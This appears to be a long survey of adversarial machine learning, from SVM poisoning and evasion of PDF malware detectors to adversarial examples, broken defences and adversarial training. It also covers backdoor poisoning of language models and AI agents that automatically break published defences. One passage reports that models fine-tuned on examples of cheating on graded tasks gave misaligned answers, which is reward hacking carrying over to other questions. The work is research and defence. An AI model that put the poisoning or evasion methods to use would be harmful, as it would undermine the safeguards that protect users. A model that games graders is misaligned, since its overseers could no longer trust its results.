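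The attacker adds one point, x_c, with a label chosen in advance, and looks for the position that maximises

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k · f(x_k))

Here f is the score given by an SVM trained on the original data plus x_c. The sum runs over separate validation examples x_k, whose true labels y_k are +1 or −1. A term is zero if the SVM classifies its example correctly by a sufficient margin, and it grows as the score moves toward the wrong class.

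Moving x_c changes f, so the attacker would have to retrain the SVM to test each position. But the SVM changes smoothly when one training point moves slightly, as long as the same points stay on the margin. So the attacker can calculate the direction in which L rises fastest, move x_c a short way, update the SVM, and repeat until L barely increases. This finds a peak of L, though not necessarily the highest one.

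Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on handwritten digits, training SVMs on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. They started with a mislabeled image, such as a 7 labeled as a 1. The attack then gradually altered the image, straightening the lower part of the 7 so that it looked more like a 1. In the runs they show in detail, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling an image without altering it did much less damage. Adding more attack images raised the error steadily.

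Kearns and Li's bound implies only that one false example in 101 can keep a learner's error from falling below about 1%, so the SVM did far worse than it had to. But the test favoured the attacker in several ways. The training set had only 100 images, and one false point presumably matters much less among 100,000. The attacker also knew the training data, although similar data might be enough. Finally, the attacker chose the false point's label, which a spammer usually can't do because the recipients decide what is spam.

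### Following the slope past a nonlinear classifier

Evasion research had so far dealt mainly with linear filters like the toy one, in which "meeting" takes 1.5 points off any message. In a nonlinear classifier, a word's effect depends on the other words, so a list of good words may not work on every message. There was some reason to hope that this would stop attackers. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues had pointed to intrusion detectors that resisted certain attacks because their models were more complex, and asked whether this was a general trend.

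Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, found a method that works on linear and nonlinear classifiers alike. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive if the input looks malicious. Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attacker tries to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much has changed and d_max is the perturbation budget. The gradient of g shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, calculates the gradient again at the new position, and continues. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere and consists of the weights. In a nonlinear one it varies from place to place, but an attacker who knows the model can still calculate it at each step.

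Following the score downhill can fail because the training data contains no examples from most of the space of possible inputs, and the classifier's score there may be flat or arbitrary. The researchers therefore added a term, which they called mimicry, that rewards resemblance to known legitimate inputs. It usually makes the route longer but keeps the search in regions where the score is likely to fall.

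In a demonstration on digits, the attack made an SVM classify a 3 as a 7. Without mimicry, the altered image looked only slightly like a 7, but the SVM reliably misclassified it. With mimicry, the image looked like a blend of the two digits.

The more practical test involved malicious PDF files. The detectors counted occurrences of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing content from a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 ordinary files, and set each detector to flag 0.5% of ordinary files by mistake. With five to ten added keywords, malicious files almost always got past a linear SVM. Evading a nonlinear SVM took more additions, and small neural networks seemed much more robust than either.

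The networks had seemed robust mostly because the first search failed to find disguises that worked. Their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped almost at once. Once mimicry gave it a direction, the attack evaded the networks too, and it evaded the nonlinear SVM more often than before. Secrecy also gave little protection. Even without mimicry, an attacker who trained a substitute on only 100 files, labeled by the real detector, did almost as well as one who knew everything.

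This ended the hope that nonlinearity alone would make a classifier secure. It could still make evasion harder, as it had with the nonlinear SVM, which matters if security is measured by the effort an attack requires. Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggested fitting the boundary more tightly around legitimate files or adding attack files to the training data, but expected both to cause more false alarms.

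### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Poisoning matters more now that language models learn from text that anyone can put on the web. Researchers have concentrated on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. They had generally assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1%. Large models therefore seemed safer, because they train on more data. A model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 0.1%, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

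Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to install a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

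The same thing happened in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Their success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A larger training set therefore gives little protection against this kind of attack and gives attackers more places to insert documents.

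Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor would survive the whole process of making a commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and nobody knows whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They nonetheless thought publishing would help defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to plant the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model.

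The percentage of poisoned data still matters for some attacks. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives a model a favourable attitude to a person, country or religion. Doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 did not make the attack more effective when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000. A reader commenting below the article suggested a plausible reason: clean examples show the model's ordinary attitudes and so counteract a general change, whereas clean text that never contains a trigger does not train the model to stop responding to it.

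SpamBayes fits this explanation. Legitimate messages containing "agenda" counteract the attacker's, and the word's raw score depends only on proportions, so doubling all the mail would not change that score.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Measuring poison by number or by percentage makes sense if clean data either weakens it or does nothing. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made the poison work. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through such unrelated output. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

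Next they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned copy now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and peaked at about 59% when 30% were poisoned.

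Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone leave the cause of the German ambiguous, because number lists and the name Michael always occur together. The model tends to link German to the task of continuing lists, which is a much larger part of each example than the name, and so ordinary conversation shows no effect. Clean lists reveal that the task can occur without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

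L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 76%. A small n_p keeps L low however much clean data there is, and in the experiment the model needed about 500 poisoned lists.

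The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits and, more worryingly, in a test with examples of cheating on graded tasks. Each cheating example came with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions that came with the same instruction. The rate was 15.7% when cheating examples made up only 20% of the training set and the rest were honest answers under a normal instruction.

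These experiments used small models and mostly a light form of fine-tuning, and one of the models learned German without any clean data when given enough poison. But the results undermine the practice of checking a batch of data by training on it separately, since the same 5,000 lists were harmless in one training set and created a backdoor in another. Testing the final mixture would help only if the test included the trigger, just as RONI's quiz set could reveal a focused attack only if it contained something like the target message. Draganov and colleagues add that nobody can yet predict the minimum amount of poison a particular attack needs.

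## 2013 to 2020: adversarial examples in deep networks and the defences that failed

In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues got malicious PDF files past detectors by following the gradient. The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, at Google and elsewhere, tried a similar search on photographs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked with deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations and had recently become the most accurate programs for recognising objects. The researchers made these networks misclassify every image they tried, using changes that people could hardly see.

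### Photographs that became ostriches

The search starts with an image x and a wrong label l. It looks for a change r to the pixels that minimises

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where each pixel has a value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network moves toward the wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues ran this search on AlexNet, then a leading network, and got it to label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Over 64 examples the average distortion was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps in which a digital image records brightness. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

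Random noise does far less damage than calculated changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet a network still recognised 51% of them. Calculated changes averaging about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero.

These results were surprising because the networks did so well on new photographs. Most researchers had assumed that a network would classify nearly identical images the same way, since a tiny change to a picture of a bus doesn't turn the bus into something else. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. A similar pattern would explain why ordinary tests never come across adversarial examples.

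Surprisingly, the examples also transferred from one network to another. The researchers split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Examples made for one network gave the other an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the changes were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks had no training images in common, so the weakness could not be due to one particular set of images. An attacker could therefore build a substitute network, as in the PDF experiments, and might not need to query the real one at all.

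The discovery also widened the range of systems whose security researchers studied. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, point out that earlier studies mostly looked at systems that provide security, such as spam filters and virus detectors. After 2013, researchers examined the security of machine learning in any application, including ones that nobody had a particular reason to attack. Serban and colleagues add that many researchers new to the field seemed unaware of the older work, and neglected threat models as a result.

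### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they were too linear. The usual guess had been that the networks were too nonlinear, with decision boundaries so contorted that every correctly classified input lay close to a misclassified one.

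Their argument begins with a single linear unit, which adds up weighted inputs as the toy spam filter does. Suppose the attacker may change every input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise each input that has a positive weight by ε and lower each input that has a negative weight by ε. Every one of these changes pushes the total the same way, so with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the total shifts by

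ε · m · n

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With ε = 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the unit converts its total into a probability with a logistic function, a total of −0.4 means 40%, and the attack raises it to 64%, although no single input contributes more than a tiny amount. If all the weights were the same size and the attacker raised or lowered each input by ε at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically shift by only about 0.017.

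Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that people have poor intuitions about this because small effects never add up in such numbers in three dimensions. A spammer who adds "meeting" to a message makes one visible change with a large effect, whereas an attacker can make thousands of changes to an image, each too small to notice.

A deep network isn't linear overall, but designers build it largely from pieces that are, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the whole network as if it were linear near a given image. The attacker calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

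x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only whether each part of the gradient is positive or negative. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, whereas the 2013 search took many.

One step was often enough to make a network misclassify an image. When handwritten digits were altered with ε = 0.25, people could still read them easily, but a network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 87.15%. Averaging the answers of twelve networks hardly helped, since an attack on all twelve still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

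In these experiments, ε limits how much any single pixel value may change (the L∞ distance). Other studies limit the number of altered pixels (L0), or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (L2), which allows a few large changes or many small ones. A perturbation budget therefore means little unless the researcher also names the distance used.

The linear view also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that once an image has been changed far enough in a direction that causes errors, it stays misclassified over a long stretch. Adversarial examples are therefore not isolated points, which two networks would have no reason to share. Different networks learn roughly similar weights for the same task, so a direction that fools one often fools another. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified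 an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this account's main assumption, that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region of the network, and found that they did not. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. I would not call the account wrong on this evidence, because the arithmetic about many small changes only needs the slope to keep roughly the same direction, not to be exactly constant. But the account does not explain why networks learn weights that respond to such odd patterns.

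### Patterns that only the network uses

A possible answer is that the odd patterns are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if on average it agrees with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

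E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ears and tails are probably robust features of dogs. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs would also help a network recognise them, but an attacker could erase it, or add it to a photograph of a cat, without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use the texture as readily as the tail.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 photographs and picked a new label for each at random, such as "cat" for a dog. They altered the photograph of the dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then put it in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the new set looks like thousands of mislabeled pictures. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested the network on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared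 with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Apart from a little leakage of visible features, the network could have learned about cats only from the faint patterns.

A harsher version of the experiment assigned labels by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then get ordinary dogs wrong, yet the trained network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. In another experiment, the researchers built a training set that kept mainly the robust features, and a network trained on it in the normal way was considerably harder to attack.

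If this is right, the network contains no mistake that could be corrected the way a programmer corrects a bug. Making the network ignore faint patterns removes information that helps it on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues note that this need not always reduce accuracy, since in some artificial problems a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training won't find that classifier.

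They do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the features are, proposing that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, like a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, which suggests that they are partly a product of the usual way of training.

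The two explanations are reasonably compatible. Ilyas and colleagues explain why a network has weights that people would not choose, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why thousands of such weights make it so easy to attack. Neither explanation led directly to a defence that kept a network's full accuracy. Other researchers were rapidly proposing defences while the theory was still being worked out.

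### Defensive distillation

One of the most promising early defences came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The "temperature" T is normally 1. A higher value makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and used its probabilities as the labels for a second network. An image originally labelled "7" might now be labelled 80% "7" and 15% "1". They trained the second network at the same temperature and then set T back to 1 for use. On handwritten digits, the success rate of the attack they tested fell from 95% to under 0.5%.

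The defence worked against that attack because the gradient the attack follows rounds to zero when T goes back to 1. At a temperature of 100, the second network has to learn raw scores about 100 times larger than usual to produce the same probabilities. Suppose that in an ordinary network the right digit beats a wrong one by 5 points. The wrong digit then has a probability of about 0.7%, and an attacker can see it rise or fall as the pixels change. With a lead of 500 points at T = 1, its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack can't tell which pixels to change. The flat scores of the neural networks in the PDF experiments had stopped the simplest attack in much the same way.

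Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by working with the raw scores. For a target class t, their attack looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

The second part measures how far the target class trails the best of the others. Once the target leads by κ points, a larger lead brings no further benefit, and the attack only has to shrink the change. The raw scores of a distilled network are large but still vary with the input, so the gradient works as usual. The attack succeeded on 100% of the images, with or without distillation, and distillation made the necessary changes only marginally larger. Carlini and Wagner could also use a larger κ to make examples on an undefended network that transferred to a distilled one.

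Distillation left the network's errors in place and blocked only one way of finding them. An attacker who knew about the defence could still find them by leaving out the softmax.

### Ten ways of detecting an attack

By 2017, several groups had designed detectors, hoping that a network could at least reject the adversarial examples it couldn't classify correctly. Some trained a second network to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Others compared the statistics of the two kinds of image. Still others blurred the image or switched off parts of the network at random, then checked whether the answer changed.

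In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They distinguished an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type but not its exact weights. The designers had mostly tested against the attacker who is unaware of the detector. Even against that attacker, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse when Carlini and Wagner used their stronger attack.

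For the attacker who knows everything, they treated a detector that is itself a network as an eleventh class alongside the ten ordinary ones. The score for this class exceeds all the others exactly when the detector raises an alarm. If the combined network classifies an image of something else as a cat, the image has fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attacker can find such an image with the same search as before.

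Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against such an attacker. Three made the attack slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. One detector had appeared to work on handwritten digits because the attack used to test it altered pixels near the edge of the picture, which are black in almost every ordinary digit. Its designers had taken this difference for a general property of adversarial examples, but it was specific to that attack and data set, and it disappeared on colour photographs.

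### Gradients that lead nowhere

In 2018, Anish Athalye joined Carlini and Wagner for a larger study, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security". They examined the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that an attacker who calculates the gradient in the normal way gets a useless answer, even though adversarial examples are still nearby.

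This can happen because part of the defence has no slope. One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. A slight change to the pixel has no effect until the value reaches 0.7, when another zero becomes a one, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by using two versions of the network. They ran the image through the real encoding to see how the network would classify it. When calculating how to change the image, they replaced the encoding with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in a useful direction often enough. For a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, the replacement can be even simpler. The cleaned image looks almost the same as the original,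 so the attacker calculates the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

Other defences made the gradient random. One resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a blank background. A gradient calculated for one size and position may not work for the next. But an attacker can average the gradients over many random versions of the image to find a change that works for most of them. This is possible because the attacker knows how the defence randomises images, even without knowing the next size and position.

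The remaining kind of defence passes the image through so many steps of calculation that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. Here too, the attacker can often find a shortcut around these steps.

The study reports the accuracy that each defence had left. The perturbation budgets differ, so the rows give only a rough comparison:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
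| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Switching off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Measuring the local geometry of the data | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Moving the image toward more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Redrawing the image with a generative network | Handwritten digits | 55% |
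| Adversarial training passed on between networks | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The designers of thermometer encoding had reported about 50% accuracy within the same budget at which accuracy was now zero. Some designers had also combined their method with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, but the zeros are for the method alone. The attack on the generative network only partly succeeded. Only the two forms of adversarial training in the last rows did not obfuscate gradients.

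Obfuscated gradients leave signs that a careful designer can check for. A stronger attack should never do worse than a weaker one, so it is suspicious if an attack that takes many small steps succeeds less often than one that takes a single large step, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one. And with no limit on how much the attacker can change the image, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* describes this last check as a way to find out whether a defence depends on obscurity. The check takes very little work, but unfortunately few designers ran it.

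### Thirteen defences whose authors knew better

By 2020, designers had largely accepted that they must test a defence with adaptive attacks, which take account of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them with such attacks.

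One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to an image can alter which values are kept, so the network's score changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to how an attacker should change the image. Tramèr and colleagues measured how the score changed at many points around the image and averaged the results. The average gave them a usable direction for the attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 1%.

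Another was a detector that applied two tests to each image. An ordinary photograph keeps its label when someone adds random noise, but a deliberate attack can change that label with a tiny step. Adversarial examples usually fail one of these tests. If they lie close to the decision boundary, random noise pushes them back across it, and if they lie further past it, a tiny step no longer changes the label. The designers hoped that no attacker could pass both tests, but Tramèr and colleagues included both in their attack's objective and found images that passed.

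The designers of these thirteen defences avoided the carelessness of earlier designers. Many adapted an existing attack to their defence, but either stopped when it failed or adapted it in a way that made it harder to optimise. An honest designer spends months trying to make a defence work and then has perhaps a week to try to break it. When the attack fails, the defence looks successful, and there is no obvious point at which to conclude that the attack was too weak.

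This is a subtler form of the error in the earlier cases. In each of those cases, the designer tested the defence against attacks invented for undefended networks, but a real attacker would change the attack after seeing the defence. Barreno and colleagues had warned about such standard tests in 2006. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* observes that most of the broken defences fell to methods that already existed when the defences were published.

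### Does repeated failure mean that defence is impossible?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. These failures do not prove that no defence can ever work. Even if thirty defences drawn at random had all failed, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next one fails at 31 in 32, or about 97%.

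But these defences were not chosen at random. Tramèr and colleagues say that they chose their thirteen for illustration and teaching, which favours defences that fail in interesting ways. Researchers also get little credit for breaking a single defence, as *AutoAdvExBench* notes, so they look for groups that share a fault. Those who try to break a defence and fail rarely publish the attempt. *AutoAdvExBench* searched over 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that might describe a defence. Thirty failures is a small fraction of that, although probably only their designers have tested most of the others, and some are minor variations on adversarial training.

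The 2018 study is better evidence because it covered every defence at one conference that met its conditions. The results were bad for the field, since its attacks broke six of the nine defences completely and one partially. The other two did not obfuscate their gradients.

The failures also had much the same cause. *AutoAdvExBench* describes masked or obfuscated gradients as the most common reason for false claims of robustness. If most of the thirty defences failed because they hid the gradient but left the errors in place, they were a thorough test of one idea and are only weak evidence about defences that work differently. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under the same attacks that reduced other defences to zero, and later studies have lowered such figures by a few points, but not to zero. Certified defences come with a proof, and if the proof is correct, no future attack within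 the stated perturbation budget can break them. Both approaches have serious limits, but any general claim that defence is impossible has to allow for them.

A defence that has not been broken is not necessarily a success. Based on the record so far, if a new method claims much more robustness than adversarial training, offers no proof, and adds a step that makes the gradient harder to calculate, it will most likely fail as soon as a specialist examines it.

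This forecast has held up well since. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a network that processes several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with some random noise, and combines the predictions of its different layers while limiting the influence of any one. The defence withstood the standard automated attacks. It also had a more unusual kind of evidence in its favour: when the researchers attacked it, the changes to the image began to look to people like the target object, which seemed to show that the network was using the features people use. Within months, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the randomness and the method of combining predictions were masking the gradient. Adaptive techniques that were already several years old cut the network's robust accuracy from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10,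 and from 48% to below 15% on the harder CIFAR-100.

### Attacks that contain mistakes

A designer who wants to test a defence properly has to rely on attack software, which is not always sound. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, a test of 102 attacks on nine networks. It gives every attack the same number of queries and records the smallest change each one finds. The best results from all the attacks form a benchmark, and an attack's "optimality" is how close it comes to that benchmark across different perturbation budgets.

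Different versions of the same attack got very different scores. APGD, one of the strongest and most widely used attacks, reached 90.9% optimality on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as how many times it restarts from a new point and which loss it uses. Some other attacks crashed under certain conditions. A company that tested its model with the weaker library could report it as robust in good faith, and neither the company nor its customers could easily tell that the test was weak.

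AttackBench can only compare attacks with one another, though. If all 102 get stuck on a defence that hides its gradients, the best of them will still score well. Checking an implementation before using it, as Cinà and colleagues advise, prevents one source of false confidence, but the designer still needs an attack that fits the defence.

### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that the best attack on most image defences came from a person writing custom code. Language models have since become good at writing code. In 2023 Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a defence presented at a leading security conference, by instructing GPT-4 to write all the attack code.

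*AutoAdvExBench* removes the instructions and gives an AI agent only a defence's code and 1,000 images. The agent must alter the images, within a fixed budget, so that the defence's accuracy falls below half of its original value. The benchmark contains 51 original, often untidy implementations of published defences and another 24 that researchers had rewritten as exercises for students.

The agents in the first version had to follow the steps a human expert would take: get the defence running, make it possible to calculate a gradient, try the single step of the fast gradient sign method, and then repeat that step many times as a full attack. The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running and obtained a gradient for 22 of them. The single step worked on 13 and the full attack on 11, a success rate of about 21%. Many of the failures had nothing to do with how robust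 the defences were. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't contain.

In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a few months later, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences by itself, and several agents together broke 37%. They broke 87% of the student exercises. The gap suggests that bad code was a bigger obstacle than understanding the attack. Even a successful attack does not prove that a defence is weak, since the researchers may have run some of the defences with poor settings.

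These figures describe the models of mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. *Claudini* (2026) used agents to design attack algorithms for language models that beat the existing ones, and argues that every new defence should be tested against such an agent before anyone trusts it. Carlini, who led the work on *AutoAdvExBench*, told a meeting of security researchers in March 2026 that "these current models are better vulnerability researchers than I am", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. He was talking about bugs in ordinary software, after the models had found several in Linux, but finding those bugs takes many of the same skills as breaking defences in machine learning.

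Cheap automated attacks could change the habits that produced so many broken defences. The agents in the first version of the benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A designer who can't afford a month of an expert's time can afford that, and so can a reviewer who doubts the result. A defence that survives may still fail against a better attack, but its designer will at least have tested it against an agent that had read its code.

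## 2017 onward: what adversarial training and certified defences achieved

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, and certified defences, which come with a proof of protection, have held up much better than the defences that specialists broke between 2017 and 2020, and they don't rely on hiding the gradient from the attacker. However, they protect only against limited changes to an image and usually make the network less accurate on ordinary images.

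### Training on the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that a network could learn from images altered by their one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into a precise goal. They looked for the weights θ that

minimise E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over images. In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed change δ that causes the largest loss L. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that keep this largest loss small. If the loss on an image is small for every allowed change, no attack limited to these changes can succeed on it.

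Nobody can try every change, so the trainer approximates the worst one with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the limit was 8/255, meaning that each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A value of 100, for example, could end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack first moves it to a random value in that range, say 105. It then calculates the gradient and moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, which takes this one to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the attack sets it back to 108. After seven steps, the trainer updates the weights using the altered image and its correct label. The attack then starts afresh on the next batch of images, because the network has changed.

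The repeated steps are essential. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images that this attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained with PGD assigned every image to the same class, so the researchers used much wider ones.

Training against PGD is useful only if PGD comes close to finding the worst allowed change. It might not, since the loss has many separate peaks and the attack could stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that a few isolated, much higher peaks might exist.

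The trained network classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% after normal training. Under a 20-step attack with full access to the network, it classified 45.8% correctly. The researchers called this "far from satisfactory" but thought secure neural networks were within reach. They published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

### Seven years of stronger attacks

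Attackers have made little progress against the 2017 network. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists a version of it with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the original figure. Three other defences published in 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3% on the same list.

Adversarial training survived adaptive attacks because it leaves the attacker little to work around. Thermometer encoding added a step that disrupted the gradient, and attackers found a way around that step. An adversarially trained network has no such step, so an attacker can calculate the correct gradient and follow it. But the attack used in training did the same thing many thousands of times, and training has already corrected many of the errors it exposed.

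The ranking's entry rules reflect the same experience. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, which describes the ranking's software, that a defence must generally have a usable gradient, contain no randomness, and not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. The ranking tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a better attack. An attack adapted to one entry lowered its score from 75.28% to 73.10%.

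The table shows some of the leading results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. All results after the first row come from networks trained with adversarial training.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2017 | Training against PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
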